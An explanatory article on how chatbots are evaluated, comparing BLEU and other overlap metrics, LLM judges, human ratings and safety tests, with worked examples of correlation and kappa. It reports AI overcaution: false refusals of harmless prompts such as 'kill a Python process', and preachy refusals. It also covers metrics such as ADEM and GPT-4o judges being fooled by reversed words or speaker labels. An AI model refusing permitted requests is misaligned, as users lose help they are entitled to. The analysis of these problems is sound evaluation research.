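# Automated Metrics, Human Ratings and Safety Tests in Chatbot Evaluation: How They Are Combined and Where They Disagree

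## Three kinds of evidence about a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the other well-known chatbots of the 2020s run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to continue a text by training on enormous amounts of writing. Chatbot evaluation means measuring how good a chatbot's answers are. Developers use it to choose between versions of a chatbot and to decide when one is fit for release.

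Most evidence about a chatbot is of three kinds. An automated metric is a score that software computes for the chatbot's answers without anyone reading them. A human rating is a person's judgement of an answer: a score, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A safety test is a set of prompts (messages to the chatbot) that checks whether it avoids harmful answers and still answers harmless requests. Developers usually have all three, because automated scores cost a small fraction as much as human ratings, and safety tests cover problems that the other two often leave out. The chatbot that does best on one kind of evidence can do worse than another chatbot on a different kind.

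### Automated metrics

The oldest metrics compare words. A person writes a reference answer, and software measures how much of its wording appears in the chatbot's answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the word sequences that the two texts share. This is reasonable for translation, where a sentence has a limited number of good versions, but most questions to a chatbot have many good answers. In *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 framework for rating chatbot answers, Zhang, Mai and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an idea for the weekend. If the reference answer recommends sports, a suggestion of dinner with friends scores very low, even though it is also a good suggestion.

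Exact-match benchmarks avoid this by asking only questions with one short correct answer. MMLU, which is widely used, is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and a program checks the letter chosen. Scoring is nearly free of error, but the exam leaves out most of what people want from a chatbot. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a small Meta model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score for open-ended answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. Fixed exams also become less useful as newer models arrive, because, as Yin, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Arena*, scores bunch near the top and no longer separate the models.

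The score out of ten came from an LLM judge, a language model that the researchers prompted to grade answers. A judge can compare two answers, grade one on its own, or grade one against a reference answer. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit to answers worded differently from a reference. It also has biases unrelated to quality. One is position bias, a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. To address this, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

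*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough prices for scoring a thousand answers: about one cent for exact match, 10 to 50 dollars for an LLM judge, and 1,000 dollars or more for people. These are orders of magnitude from the literature, but they explain a lot about how chatbots are evaluated in practice. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Lowe's in which an LLM judge scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. It had scored more than two million in all. People labelled 12,980 of them, under 1%, and only one person labelled each record, so there is no way to measure how often two labellers would have agreed.

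### Human ratings

The form of the question matters a good deal. For *HELM Instruct*, crowd workers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Two sets of scores for one answer cost 76 cents before platform charges, or 760 dollars per thousand answers, which fits the rough prices above. Scales measure each quality separately and show how far an answer is from perfect, but two raters who think equally well of an answer may give it different scores.

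Asking raters to choose between two answers removes that problem, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that raters often agree more when they only have to choose. But a choice gives less information, because it doesn't show whether either answer was good. A thumbs-up inside a product gives even less, since the user has no second answer to compare and no stated criterion. Collecting these ratings costs the developer almost nothing, but they come only from users who bother to press the button.

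Human ratings also depend on who is rating. Lay raters can judge whether an answer is clear and polite, but often can't tell whether it is true. Experts can in principle, though researchers use the word "expert" loosely. The 58 "expert-level" labellers in Zheng and colleagues' study were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowd workers. That differs from having specialist knowledge of the subject, as a cardiologist does when rating an answer about heart failure.

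Unlike hired raters, real users know what they wanted. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, so they are no better placed than lay raters to judge facts. The largest public source of user votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by June 2026.

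### Safety tests

A safety test needs both harmful and harmless prompts. Testers use the harmful prompts to measure the violation rate, which is the share that the chatbot answers in a way its rules forbid. They use the harmless prompts to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share that the chatbot declines to answer. Harmless prompts are most useful when they look dangerous. For example, *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, with the harmful "kill a person".

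Either rate alone is nearly worthless. A chatbot that refuses every message, which Röttger and colleagues call "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", has a violation rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%. One that answers everything has the reverse.

Refusals are phrased in many ways, so the team had two people label each answer by hand. Their labels matched for 94% to 98% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. Raters agree less about quality. When Zheng and colleagues had people choose the better of two answers, two raters agreed 63% of the time, or 81% excluding ties. Whether a chatbot refused is mostly a matter of fact, but deciding whether it should have refused takes judgment.

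Correctness falls outside these tests altogether. In *XSTEST*, any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, however inaccurate it is.

### One question and three answers

An invented example shows how the measures compare. A user asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" The reference answer is "Find the process ID with ps, then run kill followed by that ID." Three chatbots reply as follows.

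- (a) "In a terminal, type pkill -f and the name of your script." This is correct and shares only the word "the" with the reference.
- (b) "Sorry, I can't assist in harming anyone."
- (c) "Find the process ID with ps, then run ps followed by that ID." This is wrong. The command displays the process and leaves it running.

The human scores in the table are invented too. The BLEU values follow from the wording, on a scale from 0 to 1.

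| Measure | (a) Correct, fresh words | (b) Refusal | (c) Wrong, reference's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Lay rater (1–5) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert (1–5) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Test that counts only refusals as safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Two-sided safety test | Pass | False refusal | Pass |

BLEU gives the correct answer the same score as the refusal. The lay rater, who doesn't try the commands, finds (a) and (c) equally plausible. A test that counts only refusals as safe might include this prompt because its makers collected sentences with the word "kill", and it would then score the refusal, the least useful reply, as the best. The two-sided test corrects that mistake but passes both the right answer and the wrong one.

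Suppose a developer uses BLEU, lay raters and the two-sided test, one measure of each kind. Answer (c) leads on BLEU and ties with (a) on the other two, so the developer picks the chatbot whose command doesn't work. Combining more measures doesn't help here unless one of them depends on whether the answer is true.

### Correlation, and agreement between raters

To find out how far two measures go together over many answers, researchers usually start with a correlation. Pearson's coefficient, for scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, is

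$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they show no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order. Kendall's τ also compares orders. It is the share of pairs of items that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

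A high correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores does not mean that the scores match. A judge that gives every answer exactly one point more than people do has a Pearson correlation of 1 with them but never gives the same score. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test of whether they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem with spoken assistants. The judges' relative assessments often followed those of human raters, but their absolute scores did not, and they recorded far fewer safety events. Such differences may be tolerable for a developer who only wants the better of two versions, but they are a serious problem for one who has set a minimum score for release.

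Agreement has a trap of its own, because raters agree partly by luck. Suppose two people each label 90% of answers "safe", at random. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If the two people agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is barely better than guessing. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but allows more than two raters and graded scales, where it treats 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

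The correction also changes real results. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with existing labels. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched 66.4% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.283. By contrast, agreement among the *XSTEST* readers was between 0.89 and 0.97 on a version of kappa for several raters.

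### Single answers and whole chatbots

Two measures can agree about single answers (answer-level agreement) or about the ranking of whole chatbots (system-level agreement). System-level agreement is often much higher, because errors on individual answers partly cancel in an average. For example, in *HELM Instruct*, scores from a GPT-4 judge correlated with those of two groups of human raters at 0.66 and 0.56 on single answers, and at 0.85 and 0.90 after averaging over each set of prompts.

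This does not always happen. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote, and ranked nine chatbots by the judges' verdicts and by the votes. All the judges agreed poorly with users on individual pairs, with a median kappa of 0.22. This was partly because Han and Kim had removed tied votes, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and the judges called ties in 12% to 22% of cases. The judges differed far more in how well their rankings matched the users' ranking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of just 0.30, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.967 with the users' ranking. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was 0.217.

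Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, and Kendall's τ reflects how many of those pairs a model ordered differently from the voters. Flash-Lite's τ of 0.889 means that it reversed 2 pairs, and Luna's 0.167 means that it reversed 15. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reversed 6, although its kappa of 0.217 wasn't far below Flash-Lite's.

High system-level correlations are also partly due to easy comparisons, because almost any measure will rank a strong chatbot above a very weak one. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, therefore calculated Kendall's τ only over pairs of chatbots with similar human ratings, and found that agreement with the human ranking dropped sharply. This is a problem for developers, because this month's version of a chatbot is nearly always close in quality to last month's.

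### From votes to ratings

The simplest summary of pairwise votes is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a chatbot wins. Win rates depend on the opponents, though, and on a site with hundreds of chatbots not everyone meets everyone. The usual solution comes from chess. Each chatbot gets a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

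$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two chatbots with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the votes. For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 64%, so the higher-rated chatbot still loses more than a third of the votes. A 200-point lead means winning about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

There are two common ways to calculate the ratings. The Elo system updates them after every game, by an amount that depends on how far the result differed from the prediction. This gives recent games more weight, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that best predict them, regardless of their order. Arena uses Bradley–Terry and then rescales the results to look like chess ratings, a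 step it calls "purely cosmetic".

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. As Zhang and colleagues observe, nobody can tell from a rating of 1162 whether a chatbot invents facts in 1% of its answers or in half of them. Small differences are also unreliable. With $n$ votes and a true win rate $p$, the standard error of the observed win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true rate of 64% and 100 votes, that is 4.8 percentage points, so the observed rate will usually fall between about 55% and 73%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 30 to 175 rating points. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks the chatbot could plausibly hold.

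### Noise, or a different target

When two measures disagree, one of them may be noisy, meaning that its result changes when the measurement is repeated. LLM judges are noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings of the same answer from each of 12 judges and found that the ratings often differed. Human ratings are noisy too, which limits how well any metric can correlate with them, so a low correlation is partly due to the raters. If two rounds of human ratings would correlate at 0.5, a metric that perfectly reproduced the raters' long-run average would correlate with a single round at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

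A measure may instead track something else, in which case repeating it and averaging the results does not help. Norman and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable as a judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges, 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), automated scores on one five-point measure averaged 3.00, while human scores averaged 1.49. In one set of conversations, automated scoring flagged 72% as related to an assignment, while people flagged 7%.

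Two measures can target different qualities without either being wrong. *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that do data analysis, found that LLM judges gave more weight to statistical justification, while human users gave more to visual clarity and presentation. Both are reasonable things to want from an analysis. Similarly, when Arena began to score the factual accuracy of answers in July 2026, it found only a weak correlation with users' votes and called the two "largely orthogonal"; voters dislike refusals, for example, even though a refusal contains no false claims.

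More data can sometimes show whether two measures disagree because of noise or because they measure different things, since only noise shrinks as the sample grows. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human winner and asked how many verdicts a judge needed to pick that winner reliably. For Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs. Human voters needed 50 or more votes on eight pairs, so Flash-Lite was less noisy than the voters where it agreed with them. Luna failed to reach the human result on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts on each. It favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the voters did, and a larger sample would only measure that preference more precisely.

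When each pair of answers gets only one vote, it can be unclear why judges disagree with the voter. Three of the judges, each from a different company, all went against the voter in 15.8% of the cases where all three picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a taste that people lack, or the lone voter may sometimes have chosen an answer that most readers would have rejected. Han and Kim think voter noise may account for a good part of the disagreement, since the same judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs of chatbots, but their data can't settle the question.

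## BLEU against human judges in online conversations

In the mid-2010s, many researchers scored their chatbots with BLEU, a metric IBM had developed for machine translation. Few had checked whether its scores for conversation matched human ratings. In 2016, a team in Montreal found a weak correlation between the two in casual chat and no detectable correlation in technical help. A later correction to the data weakened the result for casual chat.

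### How BLEU works

BLEU stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the metric in their 2002 paper *BLEU* as a substitute for human judges of translation. Human evaluations could take months, but developers wanted to know the effect of each day's changes. The researchers assumed that the closer a machine's translation is to a professional's, the better it is.

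The software first counts how many of the machine's words also appear in a reference. With a simple count, "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", because the reference contains "the". BLEU therefore clips each word's count to the highest number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice, so the score drops to 2/7. The software then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, which gives four precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, each calculated from counts pooled across the whole test set.

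Long matches are much rarer than short ones, so $p_1$ would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product.

Precision alone would reward saying very little, since a translation that consists only of "of the" matches any reference containing those words. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty (BP). If the machine's text has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the penalty is 1 when $c$ is larger than $r$, and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. Against a 16-word reference, a two-word text keeps only $e^{-7}$, or about 0.1%, of its score. The full formula is

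$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU worked well for translation. Papineni and colleagues scored five sets of translations, three from commercial systems and two from human translators, and BLEU ranked them in the same order as human judges did. But they warned that BLEU scores only need to match human judgments when averaged over a whole test set, and that scores for single sentences often won't match.

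### A good reply that scores near zero

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example of what goes wrong in conversation. One person suggests seeing a movie, and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." Suppose that a chatbot replies, "Oh sure, I heard the film about Turing is out." (This is their example with an "I" added, so that the two replies share one word.)

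The chatbot's reply has ten words and the reference has nine, so there is no brevity penalty. One word in ten matches, and no longer sequence does:

$$p_1 = \tfrac{1}{10}, \quad p_2 = \tfrac{0}{9}, \quad p_3 = \tfrac{0}{8}, \quad p_4 = \tfrac{0}{7}$$

A single zero makes the product zero. Zeros are rare in a large translation test, which pools the counts, but common in single replies, so most software replaces them with a small number. Replacing each zero count with 0.1 gives a score of $(0.1 \times 0.0111 \times 0.0125 \times 0.0143)^{1/4}$, or about 0.02.

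The reply "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's go see a movie" contradicts itself, but its 1- to 4-gram precisions are 6/10, 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7, which give it a BLEU score of 0.52.

BLEU also ignores the message the chatbot is answering. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that changing this message can make a reply irrelevant without changing its BLEU score.

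### The 2016 comparison

Liu and colleagues used two collections of online conversations: casual chat from Twitter, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems on the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each and gathered five possible next messages for every one:

- a message picked at random from elsewhere in the collection
- a message found by TF-IDF, a keyword search
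- an existing message chosen by a neural network called the Dual Encoder
- a new message composed by another neural network, HRED
- a message written by a person for the study

Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies in each collection from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The team excluded two volunteers whose kappa with the others was below 0.2. The median kappa was about 0.55. When the team randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, so noisy ratings can't explain the low correlations that followed.

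Three of the metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, compare words. BLEU-2 uses sequences of up to two words, BLEU-3 up to three and BLEU-4 up to four. The version of ROUGE used here is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. METEOR also counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches. The other three metrics use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Greedy matching pairs each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text. The embedding average and vector extrema each reduce a whole message to one list of numbers.

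The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores. An asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. The middle column comes from the later correction.

| Metric | Twitter, 2016 | Twitter, corrected | Ubuntu, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36* | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34* | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34* | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | – | 0.06 |
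| Greedy matching | 0.21* | – | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23* | – | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21* | – | 0.09 |

No metric correlated significantly with human ratings on Ubuntu. With only 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the true correlations weren't necessarily zero. BLEU-4's could have been as high as 0.3. Liu and colleagues think Ubuntu was harder because its correct answers contain specific technical words that the programs seldom produced.

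The Twitter results were weaker than they looked. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 with human ratings came almost entirely from the tiny numbers the software substituted for zeros. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the", which matter little to a tweet's meaning, cut BLEU-2's correlation from 0.36 to 0.20.

A year later, Lowe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2016 study, corrected it after noticing that every message in its data began with a speaker marker. These markers had nothing to do with the content, but they helped replies match the references on two-word sequences. Without them, no correlation for BLEU or ROUGE remained significant. On a new set of 4,104 Twitter replies, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation was 0.04.

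These results are all for individual answers, whereas BLEU was meant to work on averages. Lowe and colleagues also compared average scores for four sources of replies (TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people). The system-level Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. They concluded that word-overlap metrics were "completely deficient" for dialogue, but four points are too few to show much, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. A better reason to doubt BLEU's averages is that a chatbot may habitually phrase good replies differently from the people who wrote the references, and averaging can't correct for that.

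These results are partly dated, because the programs were very weak by today's standards and two of the three only picked existing messages. But their cause remains, since a message still has many good replies and a test set usually contains only one. A later study of four Llama 2 chatbots found that some automated benchmarks do track human preference.

### More references, or a metric trained on human scores

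The obvious remedy is to collect several references for each message. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier metric, deltaBLEU, which compares a reply with several references that people have rated for quality. It correlated weakly to moderately with human judgements on Twitter. Even with several references, ordinary BLEU did not correlate strongly with human judgements. Liu and colleagues expected overlap metrics to need an impractical number of references, and people rarely have time to write and rate so many. Extra references also raise scores. In the original translation tests, the same human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four, so results from tests with different numbers of references aren't comparable.

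Lowe and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict human scores. They called it ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model. Crowd workers rated the 4,104 Twitter replies from 1 to 5, with one score per reply. ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference and the chatbot's reply into three lists of numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{x \cdot Mz + y \cdot Nz - \alpha}{\beta}$$

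The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first term is high when the reply fits the conversation, and the second is high when it resembles the reference. Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ratings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the result on the 1-to-5 scale.

ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on 616 replies to conversations that were not in its training data, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. It did much worse on unfamiliar chatbots. When the team left one source of replies out of training and tested ADEM only on that source, the correlation averaged 0.15, and it was 0.03 when the source was the Dual Encoder. Some of that drop may be because replies from one source vary less in quality. But a developer testing a new chatbot would also be using ADEM to score replies from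 a single source that it was not trained on.

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that ADEM was easy to fool. ADEM gave a mean score of 2.75 to Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. Reversing the word order left the mean at 2.75, and the reversed reply scored higher than the original in 49% of cases. Using the previous conversation as the reply raised the mean to 3.03. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the original in 87% of cases.

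The team also searched a database of 470,000 tweets for replies that ADEM would score highly. ADEM's top choices for each conversation scored 3.93 on average, but people who rated 250 of them gave an average of 1.9. Training a chatbot to maximise ADEM scores would probably have produced replies like these.

Part of the trouble is that the score for a given conversation and reference depends on a single weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, so a reply that happens to suit the usual weights can score well in almost any conversation. Lowe and colleagues had also noticed that training pushed the scores towards the middle of the scale, because it penalised large errors heavily. ADEM still reached a correlation of 0.43 because the test replies were all real messages from people or chatbots, and none had its words in reverse order.

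### Scoring by language models

LLM judges avoid BLEU's main problem because they need no reference answer. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) compared several such judges with human ratings on two collections of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human ratings most closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.56 on casual dialogues and 0.62 on dialogues about supplied facts.

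They also altered the reference replies in ways similar to those of Sai and colleagues, and counted how often the altered version scored higher than the original. With GPT-4o as the judge on the casual dialogues, ungrammatical versions scored higher only 5% of the time, but versions with a label such as "teacher:" in front did so 27% of the time. Speaker labels had also distorted the 2016 results, though in a different way.

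The label worked only 3% of the time when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's single score with an average of the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each. However, τ on the casual dialogues fell slightly, to 0.53. A developer who compared the two versions only by their correlation with human ratings would therefore have picked the version on which the label worked more often.

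Judging a whole conversation is harder than judging one reply. In 2025, the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) asked teams to predict how people would rate conversations on ten qualities, including empathy, trust and relevance. For the test set, undergraduates chatted with one of six chatbots for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* that the best average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.17. It came from the organisers' baseline, a small Llama 3 model with a simple prompt, which beat both competing teams.

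The baseline's average correlation of 0.17 overstates its agreement with the human judges, because the organisers averaged absolute values in case a team had scored some quality backwards. A correlation of −0.11 for trust therefore counted as 0.11. With the signs restored, the average is 0.12. The metrics did better on overall quality, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.38, but they all rated the Mistral chatbot relatively highly, while the students ranked it significantly lower.

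This doesn't show that LLM judges in general are so poor, because the rules limited teams to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models even then. The human scores were also unreliable. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), who entered the competition, note in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* that each conversation had only one rater. They also blame a change of scale. Relevance, for example, ran from 0 to 100 in the training data and from 1 to 10 in the test. Changing the range can't by itself alter a rank correlation, but it may mean that the raters were answering a somewhat different question.

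### Closer agreement where people agree

A dataset from the freelancing company Upwork shows more clearly how much human disagreement matters, because five people rated every reply. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to produce everyday conversations, such as a customer cancelling a subscription, and then had language models write alternative versions of individual turns. Annotators scored how similar each version was to the writer's own in content and style, and separately judged whether the model's version was a reasonable thing to say.

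Human scores for similarity of content had a correlation of 0.34 with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, between 0.23 and 0.40 with four LLM judges, and 0.58 with an embedding metric. Overlap metrics do fairly well here partly because the annotators were scoring resemblance to a reference, which is what ROUGE is supposed to measure. A good reply with different content was meant to score low.

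The LLM judges matched the human annotators much better when the annotators agreed with each other. For a judge that answered yes or no, agreement with the most common human score was 0.76 when only two of the five annotators had chosen that score, 0.80 when three or four had, and 0.93 when all five had. For a judge using a five-point scale, the figures were 0.34, 0.38 and 0.63.

So some of the disagreement between judges and people comes from people disagreeing with each other. But the unanimous cases, about a quarter of the total, were probably also easier. Annotators agreed most about the random messages and reworded copies of the writer's own turn that the researchers had included as checks, and almost any judge should get those right. Disagreement among raters also doesn't explain the whole gap, since the five-point judge still fell well short of full agreement when all five people had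 given the same score.

### Overlap metrics in 2026

Developers of chatbots that answer questions about an institution still have a reason to use overlap metrics, because a question about a university's programmes or facilities has fewer good replies than a suggestion to see a movie. Liu and colleagues themselves expected BLEU to do better on constrained tasks. Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues (2026) tested this at a technical institute in Indonesia in *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric*. Seventy-five students rated ChatGPT's answers to questions about the institute on a four-point scale. The researchers then compared 44 of the answers with verified references, using ROUGE and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU.

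Over all 44 answers, the Spearman correlation with the students' scores was 0.38 for ROUGE-L, the longest-series version of ROUGE, and 0.35 for SacreBLEU. That is much better than the corrected Twitter figures, and even a weak metric can save some human labour if a small human sample corrects it statistically. The results differed by criterion:

| Criterion | Answers | ROUGE-L | SacreBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
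| Accuracy | 10 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Relevance | 12 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Clarity | 11 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Up-to-date response | 11 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

ROUGE-L's correlation was lowest for accuracy, which is probably what an institution cares about most. A plausible reason is that an answer with the wrong fee or date can differ from the reference by a single number. But with ten answers, the accuracy correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.6. The range for the clarity criterion is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, which overlaps with this, so the difference between the criteria may be chance.

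The way the researchers chose the answers probably raised the correlations too. For each question, they looked for one answer at each student score from 1 to 4. Real ratings varied much less. On one accuracy question, 60 of the 75 students gave the top score, and it is much harder to tell answers apart with a metric when people like nearly all of them.

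## Four Llama 2 chatbots on 160 benchmarks

BLEU correlated weakly with human ratings of single replies, but developers of large language models mostly look at average scores on exams such as MMLU. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with human preferences for four Llama 2 chatbots. Chatbots that people preferred scored higher on most benchmarks, but those preferred on safety prompts tended to score lower. Four chatbots are too few to establish either pattern. Later studies with more chatbots support the link between benchmark scores and preference, while results for safety depend heavily on the test and on which chatbots the researchers include.

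### One family in four sizes

The chatbots were Meta's Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model. The researchers chose models from a single family so that they would differ in little besides size.

They ran each model on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and programming, which gave 160 scores per model. Some tests gave more than one score. MMLU gave 57, one for each subject, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gave four, from different ways of marking the same problems.

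For the human scores, 2,104 paid annotators compared the Llama models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn samples (one prompt and its answers) and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three annotators scored each comparison from 1 (strong preference for Llama) to 7 (strong preference for GPT-3.5). The researchers averaged the scores within 55 topics, such as proofreading and career advice, and reversed the scale so that higher meant better for Llama. They correlated each of the 160 benchmarks with each topic, which gave 8,800 correlations, each calculated from four pairs of numbers.

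Average benchmark scores correlated strongly with average human ratings in every broad area of conversation. The benchmarks that best tracked human preference included MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. None of these resembles a conversation, so they probably tracked preference because the larger models were better at nearly everything.

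Human ratings on two narrower topics, language assistance and open question answering, had almost no correlation with most benchmarks. On adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety prompts, the correlation was negative, meaning that annotators liked Llama less, relative to GPT-3.5, as Llama's benchmark scores rose.

### Why the safety scores fell

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two explanations. More capable models may break safety rules more easily, or safety benchmarks may be poor, for which they cite the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. The second explanation doesn't fit well, because the scores that fell measured human preferences, while *Safetywashing* examined automated benchmarks.

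The design also leaves open whether the larger models were less safe, because the comparison with GPT-3.5 shows which answers annotators preferred, not how often each model broke the rules. Suppose a small model gives forbidden answers to 10 of 100 harmful prompts and a large one to only 5, while GPT-3.5 refuses all 100. If the large model's refusals are preachy, it may lose to GPT-3.5 more often than the small model does, despite giving fewer forbidden answers. Annotators may also sometimes prefer the answer that breaks the rules, so a model's score could fall even as it gives fewer harmful answers.

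Meta had measured safety violations separately in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the models. Raters scored answers for safety, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. Llama 2 Chat had relatively low violation rates, and an automated count of toxic answers was effectively zero at every size. These results make a large rise in harmful answers less likely, though they come from different prompts. The toxicity count also shows a limit of correlation, since a score that is zero for all four models can't correlate with anything.

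### What four data points can show

A correlation over $n$ chatbots is significant at the 5% level if its size exceeds

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table. For four chatbots $t$ is 4.30, so the correlation must exceed 4.30/√20.5, or about 0.95. Four is in fact a special case. If two measures are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Half of all such correlations will be stronger than 0.5 in one direction or the other, and among 8,800 of them about 440 will pass 0.95 by luck.

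Using ranks doesn't help, because even a perfect rank correlation across four chatbots isn't significant at the 5% level. Four chatbots can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated measures will produce the same order or its exact reverse one time in 12 (about 8%).

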